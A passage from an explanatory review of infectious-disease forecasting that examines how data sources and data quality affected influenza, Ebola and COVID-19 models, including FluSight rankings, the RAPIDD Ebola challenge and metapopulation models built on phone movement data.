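Ray and colleagues also tried to correct the data from the older systems. They scaled up FluSurv-NET to allow for patients whom hospitals never tested, and used ILI+ in place of the raw clinic figures. Removing both corrections improved the forecasts slightly. This is probably because Flusion rescales every series anyway, so an old series can be useful if it rises and falls as admissions do, even if its level is wrong. The level matters much more in an evidence synthesis, where an incorrect one would bias the estimate.

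In *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, Meyer and colleagues (2024) used other data to reconstruct the admissions that hospitals would have reported in earlier years. Their ensemble was among CDC's top five models in both 2022–23 and 2023–24. The added history helped their forecasts too, though no published ablation shows this as clearly as Flusion's does.

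Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon University group behind COVIDcast, used Flusion's approach to train one flu model on data from the two older systems, and used recent emergency department visits as a predictor in another. Shemetov and Weber (2025) report in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* that, in tests, emergency visits improved the model more than Google symptom searches or wastewater did. If anything, the tests favoured the searches, because Delphi simulated a delay of about a week for emergency visits but gave the model the latest search data with no delay.

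In the 2024–25 flu season, the model with emergency visits scored about 10% better than Delphi's actual submissions on WIS per head of population, which gives small states as much weight as large ones, but it scored worse on ordinary WIS. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emergency visit data, because the submissions also combined several models. In addition, emergency visit data go back only a few years, so the model that used them left out data from the older systems. The result could therefore understate what emergency visits would add to a model that also used the older data.

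Delphi's COVID-19 forecasts give a fairer comparison, because there were no older systems to give up for COVID-19. Two versions of the model were effectively identical except that only one included emergency visits. That version was more accurate, and it beat the COVID-19 hub's ensemble on every measure Delphi used.

Better versions of the existing data might help flu forecasts more than a new source. Delphi reran the emergency visit model with final figures instead of preliminary ones, and the model's WIS improved by about 20%. This is an upper limit on what correcting for revisions could achieve. When Delphi tried correcting the flu admissions data, the forecasts got worse.

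### After 2023–24

The 2024–25 season was the worst in 15 years and very different from the previous two. PSI-PROF, a model from another team, took first place from Flusion on mean WIS, with the lowest score (128.6) among models that submitted regularly. Delphi's submissions, which used both the older systems and emergency visits, scored 139.7, close to the FluSight ensemble's 140.8. Many models, including the best ones, predicted the decline too early. Delphi warns against reading much into the averages because individual scores varied widely.

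A newer model also gained from a larger stock of past epidemics, most of them simulated. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, describe Influpaint, which treats a flu season as an image with weeks along one side and states along the other. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates pictures by gradually removing random noise, to fill in the weeks that have not happened yet. Real surveillance supplied only 20 training seasons, so the researchers added 1,240 from epidemic simulations:

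| Training data | Total WIS, 2023–24 and 2024–25 |
|---|---|
| 30% real, 70% simulated | 647,816 |
| 70% real, 30% simulated | 704,939 |
| Real only | 707,704 |
| Simulated only | 724,125 |

The best mixture of simulated and real data had 8% less error than real data alone. Simulations alone did worst, despite providing 62 times as many seasons as the surveillance data. Lemaitre and Lessler ran these comparisons on final admissions figures, which makes the scores look better than they should.

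Influpaint's live results were mixed. In 2023–24, it ranked 24th of 27 models on mean WIS. The later version, rerun on final data, would have ranked 5th of 33. In 2024–25, it ranked first of 36 in real time on mean WIS but 11th on relative WIS, which adjusts for the forecasts each team skipped, so it may have skipped some of the harder forecasts. Its 90% intervals were also far too narrow and contained only 53% of outcomes.

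Flusion, PSI-PROF, Influpaint and Delphi's model were all still submitting forecasts in May 2026 (CDC, 2026). *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten seasons of the challenge, ending with 2024–25. It is still unclear whether models that use several data sources did better in 2025–26.

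## Ebola in West Africa: official counts, online reports and a simulated test

When Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone from late 2013, modellers had no known earlier outbreaks in West Africa to train their models on, whereas US influenza forecasters had many past seasons. The epidemic caused more than 28,000 reported cases and 11,000 deaths. Several organisations counted the same cases and got different numbers, so researchers could later examine how the choice of count affected estimates and forecasts.

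### Two official records

Health workers filled in a paper form for each patient, and staff later typed the forms into a database called the line list, which has one row per case. The affected countries also reported daily totals. Cori, Donnelly and colleagues (2017) explain in *Key data for outbreak evaluation* that the line list held the details needed to estimate quantities such as the incubation period, but was less up to date than the daily totals. Because of this delay, a simple plot of the line list suggested at every point in the outbreak that the epidemic was declining.

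Suppose that 100 people fall ill in each of three weeks, and that the line list so far contains 95, 70 and 30 of them. Cases seem to have dropped by about two-thirds, although the true weekly number is constant. Analysts could work out how long records took to arrive by comparing the line list with the daily totals and with its own earlier versions. If 30% of cases usually appear within a week, the latest count of 30 implies about 100. Analysts used this kind of correction to adjust their projections. This was easier than resolving the conflicts in the English HIV and influenza models, because the cause and direction of the disagreement were clear.

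The two records were useful for different things, and *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* recommends quickly releasing both population-wide totals and detailed information on some chains of transmission in future outbreaks.

Both records had other faults. Cori and colleagues cite an estimate that surveillance recorded fewer than a third of cases. If this share had been constant, it would have cancelled out of the reproduction number, as it did for the English COVID-19 data, but it probably changed. Patients overwhelmed many health facilities in late 2014, and more facilities opened afterwards, so the line list is likely to be more complete for the end of the epidemic. Liberia and Sierra Leone also tested people who had already died, but Guinea did not, so these people never became confirmed cases there. Differences in confirmed cases between the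 countries therefore partly reflect their testing rules.

### Online reports in a model of spread

Online reports were available earlier than most official figures. ProMED is a network whose experts review reports from news media, officials and clinicians before posting them. HealthMap collects online news, eyewitness accounts, official notices and ProMED's posts. ProMED first posted about Ebola cases in Guinea in March 2014, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not publish its first situation report on the epidemic until the end of August.

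In *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping of the risk*, Bhatia, Lassmann and colleagues (2021) ran the same model on data from ProMED, HealthMap and WHO. The online feeds gave cumulative totals for each country on irregular dates. The researchers removed duplicate and inconsistent entries, filled the gaps by interpolation, and then calculated daily cases.

Choices made in this kind of cleaning can change whether an outbreak seems to be speeding up or slowing down. Suppose a feed gives cumulative totals of 100 on day 0, 130 on day 3, 121 on day 5 and 170 on day 8. A cumulative total should not fall, so the 130 or the 121 is probably wrong. If the analyst removes the 121 and fills the gaps with straight lines, new cases seem to fall from 10 a day to 8. If the analyst removes the 130 instead, they seem to rise from about 4 a day to about 16. Interpolation also needs the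 later total, which a forecaster working during the gap would not have.

Even after cleaning, the case counts from WHO, HealthMap and ProMED differed substantially, especially around the peak of the epidemic. Weekly cases from HealthMap had a correlation of 0.74 with WHO's, and those from ProMED had a correlation of 0.44. Some of the difference arose because WHO included probable cases and the online feeds did not. As a result, estimates of the reproduction number also differed. The correlation between estimates from ProMED and WHO data was 0.72 in Sierra Leone but only 0.30 in Guinea.

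The model itself is a renewal model extended to many countries. New cases in country $j$ on day $t$ depend on recent cases everywhere:

$$I_j^t\sim\text{Poisson}\left(\sum_i p_{i\to j}\,R_i^t\sum_s\omega_s\,I_i^{t-s}\right)$$

Here $R_i^t$ is the reproduction number in country $i$, and $\omega$ is the distribution of the time from one person's symptoms to the symptoms of someone they infect, which averaged 14.2 days. The remaining term, $p_{i\to j}$, is the probability that an infectious person moves from country $i$ to country $j$. Privacy concerns had kept mobile phone records out of reach during the epidemic, and those records would not have covered travel between countries. Bhatia and colleagues instead used a gravity model, which assumes that people travel more to large places and less to distant ones:

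$$p_{i\to j}=(1-p_{\text{stay}})\,\frac{N_iN_j/d_{ij}^{\,\gamma}}{\sum_{x\ne i}N_iN_x/d_{ix}^{\,\gamma}}$$

$N$ is a country's population, $d$ is the distance between two countries, $p_{\text{stay}}$ is the probability that an infectious person stays in the same country, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly travel falls with distance. Suppose current cases in one country will lead to 50 new infections and $p_{\text{stay}}$ is 0.98. On average, one of the 50 will occur abroad. If one of two possible destinations has twice the population of the other but is twice as far away, they share this risk equally when $\gamma=1$, and the nearer country has two-thirds of it when $\gamma=2$.

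The fit estimated $p_{\text{stay}}$ and $\gamma$ from the case counts, so the model contained no independent evidence about travel, only an assumption about the general pattern of movement.

### How the three feeds compared

Each week, the researchers estimated reproduction numbers from the latest two weeks of data and projected cases four weeks ahead, assuming that transmission would stay the same. The forecasts were far too confident with every feed:

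| Feed | Correlation with WHO's weekly cases | Weeks inside the 95% forecast interval |
|---|---|---|
| ProMED | 0.44 | 48.7% |
| HealthMap | 0.74 | 49.8% |
| WHO | – | 53.7% |

With ProMED data, the forecast intervals contained 58% of the observed counts one week ahead and 45% four weeks ahead. This coverage was lowest, at 31%, when the epidemic was growing and the intervals were narrowest. The model tended to predict too many cases during growth, probably because new control measures were reducing transmission, and too few during decline. The intervals may also have been too narrow because the model used a Poisson distribution, which gives an expected count of 100 a standard deviation of only 10. Ebola counts vary more than that because a few patients infect many others.

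WHO's small advantage in coverage is hard to interpret because Bhatia and colleagues scored each set of forecasts against later data from the same feed. A feed with wrong counts could therefore do well if it was smooth and predictable. HealthMap's data matched WHO's much better than ProMED's did, yet coverage for the two was almost the same. The WHO figures also came from a heavily cleaned dataset released about a year after the epidemic ended, so no forecaster could have used them at the time. A fairer test would be to run the model on each feed as it stood on the forecast date and score every forecast against WHO's final counts.

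Bhatia and colleagues also never ran the model on two feeds together, and they suggest combining fast online reports with slower official data as future work. They showed that the model could run on online reports alone, but they didn't measure what those reports would add to official counts.

The model was better at predicting whether a country would have any cases. One week ahead, it raised an alert for 93.7% of the weeks with cases and correctly raised none for 96.0% of the weeks without cases. Much of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because a country with an active outbreak will usually have more cases the following week. Outside the three worst-affected countries, the figures were 85.7% and 81.7%. For weeks that followed one with no cases, they were 83.3% and 82.0%, so an agency using these alerts would have received a false alarm in nearly a fifth of the weeks when a country remained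 free of cases. The researchers also chose the alert threshold that gave the best results on these same data, so performance in a new outbreak would probably be worse.

The model ranked the true source as most likely for four of the five countries that imported Ebola from within the region. This is encouraging for such a crude description of travel, although there were few candidates because few countries had cases that could spread.

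### Cumulative counts and false precision

Bhatia and colleagues converted cumulative totals to new cases before fitting their model, but many other modellers fitted the totals directly. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 published studies and found 16 single-country estimates of the basic reproduction number with 95% intervals. The median interval was about 85% narrower for the 11 models fitted to cumulative counts than for the five fitted to weekly or similar counts.

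The narrower intervals did not come from better information, since anyone can calculate one series from the other. They came from treating the errors in successive totals as independent. If $\varepsilon_s$ is the reporting error in week $s$, the error in the running total after $t$ weeks is

$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_t$$

An overcount of 30 in the first week raises every later cumulative total by 30, but standard fitting methods treat each total as independent evidence.

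Suppose that a district has 100 cases every week, and that weekly reporting errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20. After ten weeks, the average of the weekly counts has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{10}$, or 6.3. An analyst could instead fit a straight line through zero to the ten running totals by least squares. The slope also estimates weekly cases, and its true standard error is 6.8. But because the running totals lie close to a line, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 1.1, a sixth of the true value.

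In the official data, the running total can hide large swings in the weekly count. *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2014) used WHO figures in which Guinea's weekly count went from 9 to 92 and then to 26 in July and early August 2014. The running total went from 430 to 522 to 549, which looks like fairly steady growth.

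King and colleagues tested the problem on simulated outbreaks with a true reproduction number of 1.4, generating 500 at each of three levels of reporting noise. They fitted a model without random variation to the weekly and cumulative counts separately. Estimates from both types of data were about right on average, but the 99% intervals from cumulative counts contained the true value only about 25% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the review's, because the review compared a few models that also differed in other ways.

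Their results for the real epidemic show the same pattern. For Liberia, fitting a model with random variation to weekly counts gave a reproduction number of 1.9 (1.7–2.2), while fitting a model without it to cumulative counts gave 2.0 (1.9–2.1). The estimates hardly differ, but the second interval is less than half as wide. In King and colleagues' forecasts for Sierra Leone, the second approach also gave much narrower ranges. Those ranges widened too slowly because the model left out the role of chance in who infects whom.

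Weekly data also made it easier to see that the model was wrong. When King and colleagues simulated epidemics from the model they had fitted to weekly counts, cases varied more from week to week than they had in Guinea and Liberia. The model assumed that everyone in a country mixes evenly, whereas Ebola moved between local hotspots. The researchers recommend never fitting a model to cumulative counts.

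### Why published forecasts were too high

Chretien and colleagues also compared 22 forecasts of total cases with later WHO figures. All 22 assumed that the response would stay the same, and 18 were too high. In the best-known projection of this kind, CDC warned in September 2014 that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by January 2015 if nobody stopped the epidemic. Governments and aid agencies then expanded the response, partly because of such warnings. The misses therefore don't show that the models were wrong about an epidemic without further action, but the projections predicted the actual case totals poorly.

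Forecasts made later in the outbreak had smaller errors, and those that looked further ahead had larger ones. Models that limited future growth, for example by letting transmission decay over time, had about 90% less error than the others. The number of parameters made no clear difference.

The review provides little evidence about which data sources helped. Of the 66 studies, 54 relied entirely on Ebola data that were already public, usually totals from WHO or health ministries. Agreement among these models would be weak confirmation, because an error in the shared counts would have affected them all.

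### The RAPIDD challenge

Researchers rarely check outbreak forecasts afterwards, according to *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, and the Ebola forecasts were hard to compare because modellers had used different data on different dates. In late 2015 a US National Institutes of Health programme called RAPIDD (Research and Policy for Infectious Disease Dynamics) therefore organised a forecasting contest on simulated epidemics. Viboud, Sun and colleagues (2018) report the results in *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*.

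The organisers used an agent-based model of households in Liberia to simulate four outbreaks. They degraded the records to imitate missing cases, reporting errors and vague situation reports, an effect they called the "fog of war". A companion paper with the same main title, by Ajelli, Merler and Fumanelli (2018), describes how they copied the way officials collected and released data during the real epidemic. Sixteen research groups and government agencies formed eight teams. Each team forecast every outbreak at five points, usually two before the peak, one near it and two after, covering 140 targets in total.

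The table gives the average percentage error of forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. The Bayesian average, which the organisers added after the contest, combines the teams' forecasts and gives more weight to models that had been accurate earlier. The autoregression predicts cases from the three previous weeks. $R^2$ measures how closely forecasts followed the rises and falls in cases, with 1 being a perfect score.

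| Scenario | Data given to teams | Median team error | Bayesian average | Autoregression | Median team $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, controlled | Patient records, little noise | 24% | 9% | 31% | 0.70 |
| 2, controlled | Intermediate | 48% | 40% | 37% | 0.69 |
| 3, controlled | Sparse and noisy | 63% | 46% | 124% | 0.28 |
| 4, uncontrolled | Sparse and noisy, little on interventions | 24% | 13% | 35% | 0.44 |

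In the first three scenarios, errors rose as the data got worse. The low percentage error in scenario 4 is misleading, because its outbreak kept growing and so had no late weeks with few cases. In a controlled outbreak, such weeks raise the percentage error, since predicting six cases when three occur counts as a 100% error. The teams did badly in scenario 4 on other measures. Their median error for the date of the peak was eight weeks, compared with zero in the other scenarios, and they all underestimated how large the outbreak would become.

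The main cause was noise in the reports around the fourth forecast point, which made cases seem to fall. Most models were fitted as if transmission had really declined. None predicted that growth would resume, including the model that had generated the outbreak, which Viboud and colleagues refitted to the degraded data. Across all scenarios, that model had an average error of 24%, slightly below the Bayesian average's 27%. Even a team with the right equations would have made substantial errors, though some of the 24% came from fitting choices rather than noise.

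The Bayesian average beat every team across all four scenarios combined, but the best single team beat it in scenarios 2 and 3. The teams' forecast ranges were too narrow, as they had been in the real epidemic. Ranges that should have contained half of the outcomes contained 39% on average. Complexity did not predict accuracy. The worst model and one of the two best each had only two parameters. The two best models used only recent data, which let them respond quickly to changes in transmission.

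### What a simulated epidemic can test

In a simulated outbreak, researchers can score estimates of quantities that nobody can observe in a real one. The organisers had set the initial reproduction number between 1.5 and 1.6, and the teams' first estimates ranged from 1.0 to 2.7. Early estimates of an outbreak's final size were off by 260% to 800%, but by the second forecast point they were within about 20%. Policymakers had told the organisers that early estimates of final size were among the most useful results.

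However, the contest does not isolate the effect of data quality, because the scenarios also differed in their epidemics and interventions. Any of these differences could have caused the rise in error from 24% to 63%. Each scenario was also a single run of a random process, and another run with the same settings might have been easier or harder to predict. Teams that studied the patient records and situation reports did better, but that may be because they put in more work.

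A simulated test is also too easy if the same kind of model creates the data and makes the forecasts, a weakness that *A multi-method study evaluating the inference of compartmental model parameters* finds in some earlier work. RAPIDD mostly avoided this by generating its outbreaks with a detailed agent-based model, while most teams forecast them with much simpler equations. But the outbreaks could include only the behaviour and reporting faults that the organisers had thought of. The teams also knew which published model had generated the data, and that every outbreak would include control measures. Later studies, such as *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*, have tested methods on the same four outbreaks, so any peculiarities in the data could affect those studies too.

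Unlike a real epidemic, a simulated one lets teams forecast the same outbreak twice, once from perfect records and once from degraded ones. Viboud and colleagues proposed this as a follow-up and suggested that the teams might not be told which version they had.

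## Mobile-phone movement data in COVID-19 models

COVID-19 modellers had data on how people moved while the epidemic spread, which the Ebola modellers lacked. England's transmission model used Google's movement data to adjust contacts between age groups. Other models used phone data to represent travel between cities or visits to shops and restaurants. Some of these modellers also ran versions without movement data, and comparing the versions shows part of what the data added.

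### What phones record

SafeGraph, a company that collects anonymous location data from phone apps, supplied much of the American data. It published daily estimates of the share of people who stayed at home in each neighbourhood, and hourly counts of visitors to individual shops, restaurants and churches. Researchers also used its records to count trips between places. *Exploring infectious disease spread as a function of seasonal and pandemic-induced changes* describes a travel matrix for Virginia, a table with one row and one column for each of 133 counties and independent cities. Each entry gives the number of people who travelled from one place to another on an average day in a given month.

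SafeGraph missed people without the right apps, tracked children under 13 poorly, and seemed to undercount bars. To protect privacy, it dropped a neighbourhood from a venue's monthly records if fewer than five phones from there had visited, which removed rare trips. Earlier checks found that SafeGraph did not systematically over-represent particular counties, racial groups, or levels of income or education. These checks are reassuring about the data on adults, but they do not help a modeller who needs data on children.

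Travel data can also miss a large share of trips. During the 2018 Spring Festival season, when hundreds of millions of people go home for the Lunar New Year, the Chinese technology company Tencent recorded 1.73 billion trips through its location service, while the Ministry of Transport counted 2.97 billion.

### How a travel matrix enters a model

In a metapopulation model, the travel matrix moves people between places. For infectious people in place $i$,

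$$\frac{dI_i}{dt}=\frac{E_i}{Z}-\frac{I_i}{D}+\theta\sum_j M_{ij}\frac{I_j}{N_j}-\theta\sum_j M_{ji}\frac{I_i}{N_i}$$

Here $Z$ is the average time from infection to becoming infectious, and $D$ is the average infectious period. $M_{ij}$ is the number of people who travel from place $j$ to place $i$ each day, and $\theta$ scales up the whole matrix to allow for missed trips. The third term adds infectious arrivals, and the fourth removes infectious people who leave. Similar terms move susceptible and exposed people.

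Suppose town A has 100,000 people, 500 of them infectious, and town B has 50,000 people and no infections. Each day 2,000 people travel in each direction, and the data include every traveller, so $\theta=1$. Town B then receives $2000\times500/100{,}000=10$ infectious people a day. If each of them infects 0.6 people a day for an average of 3.5 days, one day's arrivals will infect about 21 people. Halving travel would halve the number of infections that start B's epidemic and delay it by about one doubling time, while stopping travel entirely would prevent it.

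Some weeks later, 2% of people in both towns are infectious. Town B now receives 40 infectious people a day from A and sends 40 back. These flows cancel, so halving or doubling travel would not change the number of infectious people in B. A travel matrix can therefore be essential for predicting when an epidemic reaches a town but of little use for predicting cases there a month later.

### Undocumented infections in China

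*Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2020) used a model of this kind to estimate how many early infections in China went unreported. The study combined daily case reports from 375 cities with Tencent's travel data. It had no travel data for 2020, so it used data from 2018 and matched dates by the number of days before or after the Lunar New Year. For example, it used travel on 1 February 2018 to represent travel on 10 January 2020.

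The equations, which the February 2020 preprint sets out in full, divide infectious people into documented cases $I^r$ and undocumented cases $I^u$:

$$\frac{dI_i^r}{dt}=\alpha\frac{E_i}{Z}-\frac{I_i^r}{D},\qquad \frac{dI_i^u}{dt}=(1-\alpha)\frac{E_i}{Z}-\frac{I_i^u}{D}+\text{arrivals}-\text{departures}$$

The share of infections that officials documented is $\alpha$. A documented case infects $\beta$ people a day, and an undocumented one infects $\mu\beta$. Documented cases have no travel terms because the modellers assumed that these patients did not travel between cities.

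Case counts from one city could not have determined $\alpha$ on their own, but infections among travellers provide a second measure of the same epidemic. If 10,000 people leave a city of 10 million and five of them turn out to be infected, about 5,000 people in the city probably are too. The calculation is harder in practice because the destination also misses some infections, but data from hundreds of cities allowed many such comparisons. Li, Pei and colleagues fitted the model with an iterated form of the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, the method that Shaman's group had used for influenza.

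For 10–23 January 2020, they estimated that officials documented 14% of infections (interval 10–18%) and that an undocumented infection was 55% as contagious as a documented one (46–62%). The reproduction number was 2.38 (2.03–2.77), which follows from the other estimates:

$$R=\alpha\beta D+(1-\alpha)\mu\beta D=0.54+1.84=2.38$$

Undocumented infections contribute 1.84 of this total. In simulations where they were not contagious at all, reported infections fell by 79%.

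The estimated travel correction $\theta$ was 1.36, but the two official totals imply 1.72 (2.97 billion divided by 1.73 billion). A single multiplier also can't correct a matrix that records some routes better than others.

Almost all the evidence for this model concerns its fit to past data. The method recovered the right parameters from simulated outbreaks, and simulations with the estimated parameters reproduced the reported cases, including their spread to other cities. Li, Pei and colleagues compared their estimate of undocumented infection with the infection rate among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan, a useful outside check on the number of infections, and the two agreed. But they did not test the model's predictions on later days or cities left out of the fitting, so the paper gives no forecast error with or without travel data.

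They did run a version without travel for the period after 23 January, when China restricted movement. In the main version, travel to and from Wuhan fell by 98% and other travel between cities fell by 80%. The two versions gave similar estimates, as the two-town example would suggest for cities that already had infections, and the remaining travel was small in any case. The comparison gives little evidence of how much the Tencent data contributed before the restrictions.

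### The same model four years later

Jifan Li, Ionides and colleagues (2024) re-examined the model in *Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for coupled biological populations* and found a fault in the travel data. (Ruiyun Li, who led the 2020 study, is a different person.) Tencent's records showed no trips to some of the small cities. Multiplying zero trips by $\theta$ still gives zero, so the virus could never reach those cities in the model, and the model gave the actual case data a probability of zero.

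The researchers repaired the matrix by adding trips from a gravity model, which makes the same assumption about distance and population that the Ebola modellers had used. They then compared the repaired model with two simple statistical models that don't include travel. The table gives the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data under each model. Values closer to zero are better.

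| Model | Log-likelihood | Parameters estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 model with Tencent travel | $-\infty$ | 11 |
| Same, with travel and measurement errors repaired | −14,985 | 11 |
| Each city's daily cases vary at random around a fixed level | −11,258 | 374 |
| Same, but each day also depends on earlier days | −10,825 | 375 |
| Repaired model with random variation in transmission, refitted | −9,088 | 15 |
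| Same, with disease durations unchanged by lockdown | −9,117 | 13 |

A difference of a few units can be meaningful here, so these gaps are very large. The repaired travel model did much worse than a model that treats every city separately, even with one unit subtracted for each parameter, a standard allowance for complexity. It beat the statistical models only after the researchers let transmission vary more from day to day and re-estimated the parameters. The 2020 model had allowed too little variation for data this erratic, a weakness King and colleagues had also found in Ebola models.

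Li, Ionides and colleagues preferred the last model in the table. The one above it fits slightly better, but only by assuming that infections lasted implausibly long before lockdown and then suddenly became shorter. In the preferred model, the reproduction number fell from 3.51 to 0.70 after 23 January, a fivefold reduction, whereas the 2020 estimates had implied a 2.4-fold reduction. The preferred model also makes documented and undocumented infections about equally contagious, which contradicts one of the original paper's main findings.

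These comparisons still use the data the researchers fitted the models to, so they don't measure forecast accuracy, though they test fit much more strictly than a plot of simulated and reported cases does. They also don't show how much the travel data affected the fit, because every version of the final model includes those data.

### Visits to shops and restaurants

Chang, Pierson and colleagues, in *Mobility network models of COVID-19 explain inequities and inform reopening*, did make such a comparison. They used SafeGraph data to simulate ten large US metropolitan areas with 98 million people from March to early May 2020. Their model connects 56,945 neighbourhoods to 552,758 venues, hour by hour. For neighbourhood $i$, new infections in one hour are

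$$\text{Poisson}\left(\frac{S_i}{N_i}\sum_j\lambda_j w_{ij}\right)+\text{Binomial}\left(S_i,\;\beta_{\text{base}}\frac{I_i}{N_i}\right),\qquad \lambda_j=\psi\,\frac{d_j^2}{a_j}\sum_k\frac{I_k}{N_k}w_{kj}$$

The first part covers infections at venues, and the second covers those at home or in other places missing from the data. Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of people from neighbourhood $i$ at venue $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the chance that a susceptible visitor catches the virus there. This chance depends on the expected number of infectious visitors, the venue's floor area $a_j$, and the share of an hour that people typically stay, $d_j$.

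In the model, halving a restaurant's customers halves both the number of infectious visitors and the number of people they can infect, so infections there fall to a quarter. This is why limits on crowding work well in the model. In Chicago, capping each venue at 20% of its maximum occupancy cut predicted new infections by more than 80% compared with full reopening, while visits fell by 42%. The modellers assumed this relation between crowding and infection rather than estimating it from outbreaks at real venues.

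For each metropolitan area, they fitted only three numbers, all constant over time: $\psi$, $\beta_{\text{base}}$ and the share of people infected on 1 March. They assumed that testing found 10% of infections throughout. Any slowdown in the modelled epidemic therefore had to come mainly from the movement data or from a shortage of susceptible people.

To test prediction, Chang and colleagues fitted the model to cases reported up to 14 April and compared its output with cases from 15 April to 9 May. In Chicago, the typical error (root mean squared error) over the later period was 406 cases a day, compared with 387 when they fitted the model to the whole period. An increase of only 5% suggests that the model was not simply overfitted to the earlier data.

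They also ran two simpler models on the same held-out weeks. One used the total number of visits in each metropolitan area but ignored who went where. The full network model's error was, on average, 58% of this model's error. The other used no movement data, assumed everyone mixed evenly, and did worse than both. This is a proper ablation, and it favours detailed movement data by a wide margin.

The benefit would probably be smaller in a real forecast, because the model received the actual movement data for the test weeks, which nobody had on 14 April. In the model, infections are confirmed about 11 days later on average, so movement up to 14 April largely determines cases until around 25 April. After that, a forecaster would have had to guess how much people would go out. Chang and colleagues accurately describe the test as a prediction of cases given movement.

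The model without movement data was also a weak baseline, because its transmission rate was constant and so couldn't reflect a lockdown. In England's model, the transmission rate could drift from week to week. With that feature, Chang and colleagues' baseline could have detected the slowdown from the case counts by early April. Outperforming that version would have been much better evidence that forecasters need phone data.

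The network can be useful even if it doesn't improve the forecast of total cases, because it predicts which neighbourhoods are most at risk. It was fitted only to case totals for whole metropolitan areas, yet it predicted more infections in the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods in all ten areas. The predicted gaps were generally consistent with real ones, although the gap in Philadelphia was very large. Residents of poorer neighbourhoods had cut their trips less, and the shops they used were more crowded. The typical grocery store they visited had 59% more customers per square foot each hour, and visits lasted 17% longer. *Human mobility and the infectious disease transmission*, a systematic review, also reports that people in poorer areas kept moving during the pandemic.

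### A link that weakened

Both models cover the first months of 2020, when movement and transmission fell together. In *It's complicated* (2021), Jewell and colleagues examined a full year of US county data with a statistical model that let the association between movement and infection vary by place and over time. In spring 2020, sharp drops in movement often coincided with falling infection rates in the most populous counties. The association varied considerably in other places and later in the year, and less flexible models averaged out this variation. Jewell and colleagues concluded that movement was not a reliable leading indicator of infection rates.

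Kishore and colleagues reached a similar result in 2022 in *Evaluating the reliability of mobility metrics from aggregated mobile phone data*, which compared phone data with estimated reproduction numbers in US counties during the first half of 2020. Travel into a county had the strongest association with transmission of the measures they tried, but mainly in urban counties, and the association weakened considerably after the first 15 weeks.

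A likely explanation is that phones record trips but not what happens on them. Suppose a lockdown cuts trips by half and transmission falls by half. By summer, trips have returned to 80% of normal, but masks and distancing have halved the risk of each trip. Transmission is then 40% of its original level, while a model fitted in spring would predict 80%. The spring association may also have been misleading. People stayed at home, washed their hands more and avoided visitors at about the same time, so a model with only phone data would attribute the effect of all these changes to movement.

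Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin avoided choosing an epidemic model at all. In *The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19*, published in 2023, they used transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one series helps to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past already reveals:

$$T_{X\to Y}=H(Y_t\mid Y_{\text{past}})-H(Y_t\mid Y_{\text{past}},X_{\text{past}})$$

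Here $X$ is movement, $Y$ is cases or deaths, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If, given recent cases, a rise and a fall are equally likely next week, the uncertainty is one bit. If adding recent movement data would change the odds to 80–20, the uncertainty would fall to 0.72 bits, and the transfer entropy is the difference, 0.28 bits. If the odds stay at 50–50, the transfer entropy is zero. Unlike a correlation, transfer entropy can detect nonlinear relations, and it excludes information that the case counts already contain.

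The researchers applied it to more than 200 European regions, using a year of data from several phone sources. Past movement did not consistently provide statistically significant information about later cases or deaths. The result varied by region and by measure of movement, and part of this variation was related to commuting patterns and to how many residents the phone data covered.

Finding no link in one region is weak evidence that movement was irrelevant there, because transfer entropy takes a lot of data to estimate and a year is short. Also, if people stay at home because they have heard that cases are rising, past cases already predict much of the change in movement, so the phone data add little even though staying at home reduces transmission. A forecaster, however, needs to know how much the phone data add to case counts, which are available anyway.

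Data quality may matter more outside rich countries. In *Existing human mobility data sources poorly predicted the spatial spread of SARS-CoV-2*, Ramiadantsoa, Metcalf and colleagues (2021) report that the mobility data available for Madagascar poorly predicted how the virus spread around the country.

### When movement may matter most

Researchers who favour using phone data can reply that these studies mostly test whether the amount of movement predicts the growth of an established epidemic, whereas a travel matrix is most informative about where the virus will arrive next. This argument fits the two-town example and the period that Li, Pei and colleagues studied, when most Chinese cities had few infections or none. But small places with few recorded trips are often the ones that have not yet had a case, and the Tencent data failed in those places.

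Lockdowns are another case where phone data might help. Movement drops at once, but case counts take a week or two to respond. Jewell and colleagues and Kishore and colleagues both found the clearest association in spring 2020, and Chang and colleagues' model did well in the same months. A forecaster could therefore give movement a large weight during abrupt changes and a small one otherwise. But few places had more than a handful of lockdowns, so there is little data to show when to switch.

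A third reply is that most critics used crude totals. Chang and colleagues' network model did far better than their model based on total visits, so knowing who went where could help even if the association with totals is weak. But they tested this only in the first wave, before that association weakened, and a detailed network would also miss the effect of masks.

### Spatial links in 2025 and 2026

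Recent forecasting models mostly use movement data to share information between places. *A spatial EHR and wastewater-informed modeling framework for respiratory virus prediction*, a preprint from May 2026, does this for counties in South Carolina. It adds mobility-based links between counties to a renewal model, so infections in one county can affect the forecast for another. The model combines hospital records with virus levels in wastewater and gives less weight to unreliable wastewater signals.

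The researchers made rolling forecasts for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another common cause of winter hospital admissions, repeatedly moving the forecast date forward and predicting the next four weeks. According to the preprint's abstract, the version with spatial links "consistently outperforms" versions without them and remained robust in counties with no wastewater or hospital data of their own. The researchers also converted county forecasts into forecasts for individual hospitals.

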